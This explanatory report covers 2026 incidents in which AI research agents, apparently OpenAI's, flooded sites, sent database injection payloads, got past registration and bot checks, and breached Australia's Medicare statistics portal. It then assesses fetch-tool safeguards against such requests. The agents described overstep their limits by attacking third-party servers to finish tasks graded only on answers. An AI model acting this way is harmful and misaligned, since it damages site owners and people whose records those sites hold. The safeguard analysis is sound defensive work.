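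The agents seem to have become more aggressive over time. Transluce found weak evidence of agents looking up Thai government data and theme park statistics in November 2025, and stronger evidence of agents finding inventive ways around access limits from 6 March 2026. The first attacks it found were in late May. Cable and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, but they don't consider it proof. OpenAI may also have changed the model or set harder questions, and the earliest activity may not have come from the same agents.

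### More than 200,000 requests for one school statistic

The Department of Education case is unusual because the requests can be matched to a specific question. They went to the department's Civil Rights Data Collection, which holds statistics about American schools. Google's DeepSearchQA, a public set of questions for testing how well AI agents find information on the web, includes a question about the same data for the 2017–18 school year. To answer it, an agent has to find which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counselors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

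The answer requires only about eight figures, two for each state. The agents first had to work out the site's numerical codes for years, measures and states, often by trying numbers in order. Even so, more than 200,000 requests in a day is a very large number for one question. Many agents were probably attempting it separately, each starting from scratch.

One request contained a database injection payload that would have bypassed the site's normal filter if the site had been vulnerable. In the 40 seconds before it, the agents had sent a series of requests with odd values in place of a state code, including a blank, numbers unlikely to match any state, and several codes at once. Some of these look like a clumsy but innocent attempt to get data for several states in one reply. Others could be tests of how the site handles malformed input, which is often how an attacker starts. Cable and colleagues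 could not determine the purpose of these earlier requests without the agents' reasoning, but the purpose of the injection is much less ambiguous.

The evidence that OpenAI ran these agents is good but circumstantial. Anyone can download the benchmark, so the match with its question shows what task the agents were doing but not who ran them. The "oai" tag points to OpenAI more directly, and 99.6% of the tagged requests used the combination of parameters needed for this question. But the tag is only text that the sender added, and it appeared in perhaps 5% of the traffic. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) nevertheless lists the attempt alongside OpenAI's other incidents.

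Transluce told the department about the attempt on 25 September, and a spokesperson replied that the department had observed no impact on its services. There is no reason to doubt this, because a large site can easily handle that many requests over a day. However, the probe failed because the site handled it safely, which the agent could not have known in advance. On a site with an injection flaw, a similar request might have exposed private records.

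### The Medicare statistics portal

One attack did succeed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a public website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The site is run by Services Australia, a government agency. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

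OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its model had submitted commands through the site's public reporting tool, without logging in, and that the server had run them. The model read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or set up a way to get back in later. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that officials did not believe "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information.

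The known damage was modest, but the agent did intrude on someone else's server, where it ran its own instructions, read private files and left a file behind. As far as anyone knows, the failed probes described above did none of this. Creating a test file is hard to explain as a step towards finding a figure on medical spending. The agent may have been checking what the server would allow, but nobody has published its reasoning.

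The owner did not notice the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tips. Staff found the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, about three months after it happened. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email. Because an unsophisticated breach of a national health agency went unnoticed for months, the absence of complaints from smaller sites is poor evidence that agents have not breached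 them too.

OpenAI apologized on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It has since confirmed that its agents accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government sites, including those of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department.

OpenAI and Transluce disagree about agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI decided that the activity was not serious enough to disclose because it "seemed consistent with public access", but Cable and colleagues found attack payloads aimed at the institute's site. They may disagree partly because they are describing different events. Information Age places an unsuccessful attempt to reach non-public data at the institute just before the Medicare breach on 19 June, whereas Transluce dates the probes it found to 20–21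 June. OpenAI may also have considered only what data the agent obtained. If so, a failed injection would look like ordinary access because the agent obtained nothing private, and none of the five failed attacks in Transluce's reports would count as an incident.

### Other developers' models

Most publicly known incidents involve OpenAI's agents, partly because people have looked for them. Wikimedia's investigation focused on OpenAI's agents, and Von Arx and her colleagues began their search after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Other companies may have fewer such incidents, or they may have found or disclosed fewer.

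There is little evidence on ordinary research tasks for other developers' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report from October on MiniMax, the GLM series and Grok 4.5, which come from three of these developers. While working on public benchmark questions, these models tried to get past a registration requirement at the US Environmental Protection Agency and checks meant to keep out bots. The report did not establish that any of them succeeded. Getting past a registration form is less serious than attacking a database, but both mean ignoring a limit that the owner set. In two other October reports, the volunteers could identify neither the model nor the operator.

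Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three unnamed organizations. It told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems and found none.

The most detailed case involving an Anthropic model comes from a hacking test. In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quoted in August. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. In one instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real open-source project, and a student in Texas warned the project's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

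AISI had told these agents to hack something and had switched off the models' safety filters. Such an agent might attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise. The agents that looked up school statistics were not in a hacking exercise, so they could not have made that mistake. Their cases are better evidence about whether an ordinary task can lead an agent to attack a site, even though the AISI agents did more alarming things.

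### Who wrote the addresses, and what the agents knew

Agents composed most of the requests in these cases. The wiki edits contained messages that the agents had written, and the Department of Education probe followed a run of variations on the same address within seconds, so users are unlikely to have supplied these requests. Some wiki agents probably also opened links that other agents had posted. Those addresses would have come from a page, but an agent originally wrote the text.

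The incidents show that some models will write an injection payload when an ordinary search fails. How the same models would respond if a user pasted in a link that already contained a payload, or if a web page offered one under a harmless label, remains unknown from these cases. A model could be careless about its own requests and suspicious of links it is given, or the reverse.

Outsiders have only the requests and the agents' public posts. The agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, stayed inside OpenAI, and the collusion.wiki researchers expected it to reveal much more about the agents' motives. An agent that writes a database injection payload must have some idea of what the text does. But it might have considered the risk to the site and gone ahead anyway, or it might have treated the payload as another way to fix a search that returned nothing, without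 thinking of the owner. The logs would look identical in both cases. The difference matters for training because a model that never thinks of the owner needs to learn something different from one that does but doesn't care.

The agents' tasks may partly explain their behaviour. Cable and colleagues infer that the Department of Education agents were being graded on whether they could retrieve specific information. The agents on the wiki were also under time pressure. A grader that checks only the answer doesn't penalise an agent for overloading or attacking a site, and an attack that works may earn the same credit as an honest search. However, no one outside the company has shown that the grading caused the behaviour.

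These agents also worked under different conditions from public ones. Information Age describes the Medicare agent as internal and without the usual safeguards of public models. A customer's agent might refuse requests that the internal agents sent. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in the research environments involved.

Nobody can yet calculate how often agents attack websites. Dividing the number of victim organizations OpenAI has notified by the billions of runs would give a misleadingly low rate, because many of those runs may never have touched the live web and the company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data in October. It would help to know the share of failed searches on real sites after which an agent tried an attack, but nobody has published that figure.

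## Safeguards in the fetching software and whom they protect

OpenAI's software was already blocking almost all of its agents' POST requests when the agents flooded DseWiki with edits. Software rules have an advantage over training because they apply the same way to every request, even when a hidden instruction has misled the model. But most exist to protect the user or the operator. Some also protect the site that receives the request, mostly as a by-product.

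### Server-side request forgery

The oldest of these safeguards protect the operator from server-side request forgery (SSRF). *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, gives the example of a site that fetches an image from any address a visitor supplies. Because the site's server is inside a company network, it can open an internal administration page if a visitor supplies the address, and it then sends the contents back.

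The attack works because other machines trust the server. As OWASP's *C10* (2024) explains, the outgoing request carries the server's identity, and many internal services don't require a password. In 2019 an attacker exploited this trust at Capital One, a bank that ran services in Amazon's cloud. Machines there can get access credentials from an internal address, and the attacker got one of the bank's servers to request them. According to *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin, the attacker obtained the personal and financial information of over 100 million people.

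Builders of fetch tools face this problem from the start because the tools open addresses on request. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the IETF, points out that the address in a tool call comes from the model's reasoning, which a malicious page can influence. Syed concludes that the software must treat every such address as untrusted, and cites public reports of server-side request forgery (SSRF) in a page-fetching tool and a browser-control tool. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes three recent cases in agent software and warns that one mishandled address can give an attacker control of a developer's laptop.

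### The standard defences

OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) recommends several layers of defence, and newer guides for agent developers fill in the details. A careful fetch tool would apply them roughly in this order:

1. The tool compares the address's scheme (such as `https`), port and host with an allowlist, a list of permitted values, and rejects everything else. OWASP advises against relying on a list of forbidden values instead, because attackers have ready-made ways to evade one.
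2. It blocks the numerical addresses reserved for internal networks, for the machine itself and for cloud credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices*, a guide to a common standard for connecting models to tools, advises developers not to write this check themselves. There are several ways to write the same number, and home-made code often misses some.
3. It checks where the host's name leads. A name is only a label, which the tool has to look up to get a numerical address. An attacker who controls the name can supply a public address for the check and an internal one a moment later for the connection. Syed therefore requires the check at the moment of connection, while the protocol's guide suggests reusing the result of the first lookup.
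4. It deals with redirects, since a harmless-looking address can forward the tool to an internal one. OWASP recommends switching redirects off. The protocol's guide also permits following them if each new destination passes the same checks.
5. A firewall or proxy outside the tool limits outgoing traffic. OWASP recommends keeping the fetching software in a separate part of the network and blocking all internal traffic that it doesn't need.

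A limit outside the fetching tool is useful because the tool's own checks can contain mistakes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could contact certain trusted sites without asking the user. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* reports that the agent's check for trusted domains was too loose, so an attacker could have registered a domain that passed. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

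An agent that browses the open web can't have a strict allowlist, because nobody can list every site it might need. In practice it relies on the second step, a list of forbidden destinations. OWASP generally warns against such lists, but this one is more defensible because the internal ranges are few and rarely change.

### Why an attack on a public site passes every check

In the earlier example, an agent looking for an old record in a public archive adds database commands to its search. The request uses `https` and the usual port. The archive is on the allowlist, if there is one, because the user wanted a record from it. The archive's name resolves to a public address both times, and the site doesn't redirect the request. The firewall allows traffic to public websites because the agent couldn't browse without it. The tool therefore sends the request with the commands intact.

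All five checks examine the destination, but the payload is in the query. GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the standard definition of the weakness as a failure to ensure that a request goes to the "expected destination". A request to the archive doesn't fit that definition, because the archive was the expected destination.

OWASP's 2025 list moves SSRF from its own category into "broken access control", according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025). This makes sense because an SSRF attacker uses access that only the operator should have. An agent can attack a public archive without that kind of access.

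The Wisconsin chapter, *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, goes further than most guidance by advising developers to check both the host and the requested operation against a list of what is permitted. Such a list is practical for a server that forwards requests to a few internal services, because its programmers know what those services do. It is much harder to write for an agent that visits thousands of sites, each with its own rules for parameters.

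### Limiting which sites an agent may visit

Agent designers have added their own safeguards, mostly after researchers showed that agents could leak private data. The simplest is to limit which sites the agent can fetch. In Anthropic's fetch tool, a developer can list either allowed or blocked domains, but not both in one request. An entry for `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com`, while `example.com/blog` covers only that part of the site. Anthropic warns that letters from other alphabets can make a malicious domain look identical to a trusted one.

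Willison considers a list of allowed domains a "much stronger mechanism" against leaks than the tool's other rules. The list fully protects sites that aren't on it, because the tool sends them nothing, but it doesn't protect the sites that are on it, since an operator who approves the archive has approved any request to it.

A strict list of allowed sites takes almost nothing away from a support agent that reads only its company's manuals, but it cuts a research agent off from most of the web. OpenAI argues that strict lists also cause so many false alarms that people learn to click through warnings without reading them.

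Blocking only particular sites has fewer drawbacks, but someone has to predict which sites are at risk. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports that Claude for Chrome blocks sensitive sites such as banks. An almost abandoned wiki is probably less well defended than a bank, but no one would think to block it.

### Anthropic's rule about addresses in the conversation

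Fetching software can also restrict where an address may come from. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, opens only addresses already in the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026, the tool also would not open addresses that Claude produced by running code in Anthropic's environment, or any address longer than 250 characters. The length limit restricts how much data one request can send out, but a payload can be much shorter than 250 characters.

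The rule became stricter in July, after Ayush Paul showed that a malicious site could use links in its own pages to get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and that it then stopped the tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. The agent comparing printers could therefore still open a review page, but it could follow the "full specifications" link there only if the address also came from the user or a search.

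Anthropic introduced these rules to protect the user's data, but they would also protect websites from most of the harmful requests that agents sent in 2026. The agents composed the URLs for those requests themselves, and a tool that rejected such URLs would not have sent the requests.

The rule would also have rejected many legitimate fetches, because many public databases, including the Department of Education's, take search terms in the address. An agent under this rule has to find an existing page with the answer, ask the user for an address, or use a separate tool that the developer has built for that database.

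The rule also doesn't protect against a payload in a link that the user pastes. Willison noted that applications may also insert other people's text into the user's messages. An address in a forwarded email could then count as coming from the user.

### OpenAI's link check

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published a safeguard meant to stop private data, such as an email address or a document title, from leaking through the web addresses an agent requests. The request may happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image, so the user may never notice.

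*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, says its author reported the leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, but the author found ways around it, and some of OpenAI's apps didn't use it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

The check that OpenAI described in January uses an index of the public web. A crawler finds addresses for the index by scanning public pages, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent may open it. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

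The reasoning is that an address that is public independently of the user's conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. Checking for this is more precise than checking a site's reputation, which a redirect can get around. If an attacker gets the agent to add private data to an ordinary address as an extra parameter, the address no longer matches the indexed one.

The warning, titled "Check this link is safe", tells the user that the link may share data from the conversation, displays the address, and offers to copy or open it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* states that the company also asks for confirmation of every link to a site that has opted out of its catalogue. A site owner who opts out should therefore receive fewer automatic visits.

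OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and describes it as a second line of defence. In most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, the model's safety training leads it to refuse. If the model complies instead, the software can show the user what information would leave the conversation, or block the request. OpenAI also applies Safe Url to pages and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent.

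**ChatGPT reportedly exempts an address in a user's message from the check for the rest of the chat.** Embrace The Red's author understands it this way, though OpenAI's post doesn't list this as a rule. The exemption makes sense for privacy, because the user has chosen to send that address. But it means the check would not block a link with a database injection payload if the user gave it to the agent.

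A URL supplied by a page could also pass. If someone posts a link carrying a payload on a public page, the crawler may add it to the index, and the address then counts as public. A crawler that opened every link it found would deliver the attack itself, as Googlebot did in 2013. Being public makes an address less likely to contain a secret, but it doesn't affect whether opening the address could damage a database.

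When an agent writes database commands or a new wiki entry into a URL, that URL is unlikely to be in any index, so the check should at least interrupt the request. Yet OpenAI's agents sent huge numbers of such requests in May and June, about four months after the company published the check. Either the research environments didn't use the check or it failed to stop the requests. Embrace The Red had warned that a good safeguard can go unused because not every developer in a company knows about it.

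The two companies' published rules differ mainly in how they treat links on pages:

| Where the address came from | Anthropic's fetch tool | OpenAI's link check |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Opens it | Reportedly opens it |
| A search result | Opens it | Opens it if the exact address is in the index |
| A page the agent fetched | Opened it until July 2026; now rejects it | Opens it if the exact address is in the index |
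| The agent itself | Rejects it | Warns the user or blocks it, unless it is in the index |

Some evidence suggests that safeguards outside the model reduce leaks. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports tests of an agent that previewed links automatically. Hidden instructions made it send data out about 89% of the time, and checks that looked only at the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Allowlists and redirect checks worked much better than instructions in the prompt.

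The results of *The Framing Gap* (2026) are harder to interpret. An OpenAI model leaked a secret in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it directly, but the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. The researchers could not see which safeguard was responsible, so the result isn't specific evidence that the link check works. Both studies measured leaks of the user's data, so a safeguard could score perfectly while letting through every attack on a third party.

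### Stored copies

An agent can avoid contacting a site by reading a copy that someone else has already collected. Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet* describes a version in which the agent asks a trusted third party to look at a website and pass on the important information.

Fetching software that reads only from existing copies of pages gives the receiving site the strongest protection available. The agent's request never reaches the site, whether it contains a payload, an edit or nothing unusual. The site still has to serve the crawler that made the copy, but that might be one visit instead of thousands.

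A cache like the one in Anthropic's tool offers weaker protection, because the tool still has to contact the site when it has no copy. To defend against leaks, Embrace The Red suggests refusing to open the same full address twice in a session, which would also spare the site some traffic. Neither measure helps much when an agent keeps changing the address, as the agents at the Department of Education did.

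Stored copies are sometimes out of date and often unavailable. Last month's train timetable is of little use for today's journey, and no crawler can save every possible result of an interactive database. The agents in the 2026 incidents were often looking for this kind of data. An agent also can't use a stored copy to book a table or submit a form.

### Asking the user to confirm

Asking the user to confirm a fetch keeps the whole web available and leaves the decision to a person. How well this protects the receiving site depends on what that person notices. OpenAI's warning is about privacy, so someone who sees it will probably look for their own name or email address in the link. If the link contains database commands but no personal data, they may reasonably conclude that it is safe.

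A better warning could state that the address appears to contain commands aimed at the site's database. The user would still have a reason to approve the fetch, because they want the page and will not bear the damage. Trail of Bits similarly argues that when users are asked to review the text an agent reads, few will check long documents thoroughly, and the review may become "security theater".

Confirmation also doesn't suit agents that work unattended. If a thousand agents each need approval for every new address, the operator has to either employ people to approve the addresses or turn off the warnings.

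### Separating sites from one another

Ordinary browsers follow the *same-origin policy*, which stops code from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing another origin's pages. If a user opens a malicious page beside a bank's page, the malicious page cannot read the user's balance. An agent that can see and control both pages can undo this separation.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. Four of them, including Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode, let the agent read content from other sites embedded in a page. In Atlas, the researchers carried out a complete attack that stole such content. Firefox was more cautious. It passed the page's text to the model only when the user clicked a button to summarize it, and its agent couldn't act on websites in the tests.

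Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The software would keep a list of every origin whose content the agent has read. While the list is empty, the agent can send requests freely. Once it contains one origin, the agent can contact only that origin. With two or more on the list, the agent can send no requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced its output.

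This would protect some third parties. The agent that read a printer review could not follow the review's link to a different site, so the reviewer couldn't use the agent to attack a stranger. The safeguard would also prevent a malicious page from sending commands to a site where the user is logged in. But it would not have stopped the archive agent, which attacked the same site it was reading.

This restriction is severe, because an agent could not compare printers from two shops in one conversation. Google uses a looser version in Chrome called Agent Origin Sets, which limits the agent to sites related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome determines which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence the result.

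### Limiting the rate of requests

A limit on requests helps prevent overload and hinders the agent little, since it usually just has to wait. Anthropic's tool returns an error when Claude exceeds either a general rate limit or the developer's own maximum number of fetches. But a maximum for each task doesn't limit the total number of requests that an operator's agents send to a site. To protect the site, the operator has to count requests to it across all of its agents.

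In the 2026 incidents, a shared limit of one request per second would have held the agents sending requests to the Department of Education to 86,400 in a day, less than half of what they sent. The same limit would have made no difference at DseWiki, where 13,000 edits in a week is only about one every 47 seconds. The server could easily handle that rate, but it was too much for the volunteer who had to delete the pages. A rate limit also doesn't stop a single payload, such as the one among the 200,000 requests the department received.

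### Identifying the agent to the site

An agent can also send its name with each request, so that a site's owner can slow it down, block it or complain to its operator. Anthropic's fetch tool identifies itself as Claude-User. If every agent had identified itself this way in 2026, researchers would not have had to use tags and timing to infer who ran them.

Identification rarely prevents the first harmful request, because the owner has to notice the agent and react. It also doesn't help much if nobody is watching, as in the Medicare breach. Other programs can copy the agent's name.

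Identifying the agent also has drawbacks for the user. Paul's malicious site showed its hidden instructions only to visitors calling themselves Claude-User, which made the attack harder for anyone else to spot. Some site owners will also block all identified agents, including well-behaved ones, which gives operators a reason not to identify theirs.

### Why a GET-only rule is not a read-only rule

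A GET request can change a site, as DseWiki showed, so OpenAI's restriction did not make its research agents read-only. The same rule would let through a database injection payload or Trail of Bits' login link, yet it blocks harmless searches on sites that use POST for them.

An operator who wants agents only to read could do better by restricting the URLs they request as well as the HTTP methods they use. A GET request normally carries its data in the URL, so an agent that edits a wiki with one has to put the new text in the URL. A ban on agent-composed URLs would have prevented the DseWiki edits even though DseWiki ignored the HTTP standard. It would not prevent an agent from opening an existing link that deletes a record. Running the agent without the user's logins would prevent many such deletions, but not on a site that lets anyone delete records.

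Reading a stored copy is the only method that is harmless regardless of how the site works. For live pages, the most practical combination is probably a ban on URLs that agents compose themselves, a rate limit shared by all the operator's agents, and honest identification. Developers could make exceptions for databases whose owners have published rules for automated searches. These measures would have prevented most of the known harm in 2026, but they would considerably hinder agents that need interactive databases. They would still let through a payload in a link that a user pasted or a search engine returned, because none of them checks the address for an attack.

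| Safeguard | Protects the user? | Protects the operator? | Protects the receiving site? | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF defences | Slightly | Yes, its internal network | Not if the site is public | Low |
| List of allowed sites | Against leaks to other sites | Yes, if internal sites are off the list | Only if it is off the list | High for open research |
| Only addresses from the conversation | Against most leaks | Partly | Against agent-composed attacks and edits | High for interactive databases |
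| Only addresses in a public index | Against most leaks | Partly | Mostly against agent-composed attacks and edits | Moderate; new pages need approval |
| Stored copies only | Against leaks to the site | Yes | Yes, against all agent requests | High; copies may be old or missing |
| User confirmation | If the user reads the warning | If the user recognizes the risk | Only if the user notices and cares | Moderate; unsuitable for unattended agents |
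| Separating sites | Yes, between accounts and sites | Partly | Against attacks that start on another site | High for comparing sites |
| Shared rate limit | Slightly | Against runaway costs | Against overload, but not a single attack | Low |
| Identifying the agent | No, and it can help attackers target it | Makes complaints easier to receive | Helps the owner block or report it | Low, unless sites refuse agents |
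| GET requests only | Against some unwanted actions | Partly | Only if the site never acts on a GET | Moderate; blocks many forms |

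## Inspecting, sanitizing or refusing a link that carries an attack

When a user pastes a link that carries a payload, most of these safeguards let it through, so what reaches the site depends on what the agent does once it has read the address. Suppose the user has asked only what the page says. The agent can respond in four ways:

1. Fetch as asked: open the address unchanged.
2. Inspect and warn: tell the user what the address seems to contain, and wait for an answer before sending anything.
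3. Sanitize and fetch: remove or neutralize the suspicious part, then open what is left.
4. Refuse: send no request.

### Fetching as asked

The argument for opening the link is that refusing it leaves the site as exposed as before. Anyone else can send the same request, including the attacker who wrote it, so the owner has to fix the flaw whatever the agent does. In 2019 the researcher Tom Anthony showed that crafted links could change what Google's crawler saw on sites with script injection flaws. Search Engine Land's *Sites vulnerable to XSS can be used to phish Googlebot* responded by advising site owners to check every value they receive. The agent may also be wrong about the payload, in which case opening the link gives the user the page they wanted.

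The owner's duty under the HTTP standard doesn't cancel the sender's responsibility, and an agent that sends a payload it has recognized still carries out the attack. It also gives the attacker the use of the operator's network address and reputation. F5's *Abusing Googlebot Services to Deliver Crypto Mining Malware* explains that many security products let requests from Google's crawler through without inspecting them, so an attack that would fail from the attacker's own machine may succeed from Google's. Sites are reluctant to block the crawler, although Paganini reported that Sucuri began blocking Google's addresses in the 2013 case.

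F5's researchers reproduced the problem with two servers of their own. They put a link with a payload on one, waited for Googlebot to crawl it, and saw the payload arrive at the other. An attacker who uses Googlebot this way can't choose when the request arrives or see the reply, so the method is no use for stealing data. An AI agent removes both limits because it opens the link when a malicious user asks and reports what came back.

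How much reputation an agent lends to a request depends on where it runs. An agent on someone's laptop uses that person's own connection. A large provider's agents may share a name and a set of addresses that many sites trust. If sites block them, the provider's other users lose access too.

### Inspecting and warning

A user often knows what the address doesn't reveal, such as who owns the site or where the link came from. A warning lets them supply this information, and it also helps people who copied a link without reading it. The browser add-on NoScript warns users about suspected script injection. According to its *Usage* page, when one site triggers a suspicious request to another, the user sees a dialog and can block or allow the request, once or permanently.

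People get used to approving permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the prompts in the company's programming agent. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't show that users approve dangerous ones. But someone who has approved thirty harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

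A warning also lets the user decide, and the user may be the attacker. A malicious user and a careless one will give the same answer to "Open this link anyway?" The agent learns more by asking something like "This address contains commands that could delete records. Is this your site?" A careless user will probably stop, and an honest tester can explain what they are doing. A malicious user can still lie, so the agent shouldn't rely on the answer alone when the payload is dangerous.

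### Sanitizing and fetching

Sanitizing a link is appealing because the user gets a page, the site doesn't receive the payload, and nobody has to answer a question.

*Hardening the Web with NoScript* (Maone, 2009) describes NoScript's first filter, released in March 2007. When one site triggered a request to another, the filter looked for code that the receiving site might insert into its page and removed it before the request left the browser. It changed as little of the request as possible, so the page usually still worked. Early versions raised a fair number of false alarms because they only compared text with known patterns. Later versions used the browser's own JavaScript interpreter to check whether the text was valid code, which Maone says brought false alarms close to zero. The user could also inspect the original request and send it unfiltered.

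The weakness of sanitizing is that an altered address may name a different page. Each site has its own rules for what an address means, and punctuation that looks suspicious may be part of the user's query. *Google Forms precompiled URLs containing %0A or %3C are not correctly managed*, a Firefox bug report that patrick.zanon filed with Mozilla, describes a link that was supposed to open a form with some arithmetic already filled in. The brackets and plus signs were missing, so "15+19" appeared as "15 19". Another contributor tried four versions of Firefox and couldn't reproduce the fault. The reporter then found that the NoScript extension had removed the characters because the sums looked like code.

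This user noticed because they knew what the sums should look like. Someone who asks an agent for a summary never sees the page. Suppose the link leads to a table of unemployment figures, and a filter in its address selects one state. The agent removes the filter because it contains quotation marks, the site returns the national figure, and the agent reports it as the state's. The answer looks normal, so neither the user nor the agent has reason to check it.

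The altered request can also do new harm. Submitting the arithmetic form would have saved the wrong sums. A link meant to archive one message might archive all of them if the agent removes the part that identifies the message. Sanitizing may also fail and leave a payload that still works.

An agent can avoid the worst problems with removing part of a link by telling the user exactly what it removed and treating the result as a different page. If a news article's link has a strange query attached, the agent might say that it opened the address without the query. This works when the path alone identifies the article, but a search or database lookup usually needs the query to specify what to retrieve.

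### What happened to script filters in browsers

Browser makers spent more than ten years trying to stop attacks carried in addresses. Microsoft introduced a filter for cross-site scripting (XSS), or script injection, in Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, and Google followed in 2010 with the XSS Auditor in Chrome 4. Both companies later withdrew their filters.

The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* describes how Google's version worked. Chrome sent the request unchanged. If the address or the submitted data contained any of four punctuation marks common in code, the Auditor compared the request with the page the site returned. A script that appeared in both might have been injected, with the site copying it from the link into its page. Chrome then either disabled that script or blocked the whole page.

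These filters protected the person using the browser. *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010), which set out the Auditor's design, recommended that every browser include a filter to protect its users on sites that had not fixed their flaws. But the Auditor acted only after the request had reached the site, so a database injection payload in the same link would already have done its damage. To protect the receiving site, a filter has to act before the request leaves the browser, as NoScript's did.

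The early evidence for the Auditor looked good. Bates and colleagues examined 145 real script injection flaws and found that 96.5% were of a type the filter was designed to cover, though this figure does not measure how many attacks it would stop in practice. To check for false alarms, they gave the filter to people testing early versions of Chrome and a related browser engine, and waited for complaints. An early version of the filter broke Facebook's chat. Four years later, *Precise Client-side Protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting* (2014) reported experiments with 1,602 real flaws and concluded that filters based on comparing text could not reliably stop attacks.

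Comparing the link with the page had a problem that better programming couldn't remove, because a script that appears in both may have been on the page all along. An attacker could therefore copy a site's own script into a link and make the browser disable that script, even if it protected the page. Bates and colleagues had criticized Microsoft's filter because attackers could use it to create flaws in sites that had none. Several popular sites, including Google and YouTube, had switched the filter off for their own pages.

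From version 57, Chrome blocked the whole page by default instead of disabling one script, which created another leak. A malicious site could guess text on another site's page, put the guess in a link, and learn whether the guess was right by checking if the page was blocked. Google fixed most of the known ways to detect a block, but not all.

Microsoft was the first to abandon its filter, removing it from the Edge browser in October 2018. *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (text/plain, 2018), by Microsoft's Eric Lawrence, explains that an Edge update had accidentally made the filter check requests within a site and ignore those between sites. While dealing with the many bug reports that followed, the team decided that the filter had long been more trouble than it was worth. Lawrence noted that a browser filter could address only one of four classes of script injection. Attackers could also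 adjust an attack until it passed the filter before using it on anyone, and it would then keep working until the next browser update.

Google disabled the Auditor in August 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons: there were many ways around it, it broke some legitimate sites, it leaked information between sites, those leaks were hard to fix, and "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." Apple kept a copy in its browser engine for two more years. Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, called the benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)" and much smaller than the work of maintaining it.

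Google's complaint that there is nothing good to do after detection also applies to agents. Finding a suspicious string is easy, but every response to it has a drawback that an attacker may be able to exploit. For example, if agents refused all addresses containing attack-like text, someone could add a meaningless database phrase to links to a rival's shop and spread them, and agents would refuse to open them.

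The leak between sites matters less for an agent, since a malicious page usually can't tell whether the agent refused a link. An agent can also read the user's request and consider what the odd text is for, whereas the Auditor had only two pieces of text to compare.

### Refusing, and the problem of false alarms

Refusing to fetch the link fully protects the site from that agent's request. The user often loses little, since an address written purely to attack a database seldom leads to a page worth reading. The agent also doesn't have to guess whether the site is vulnerable, which it can't find out without sending the payload.

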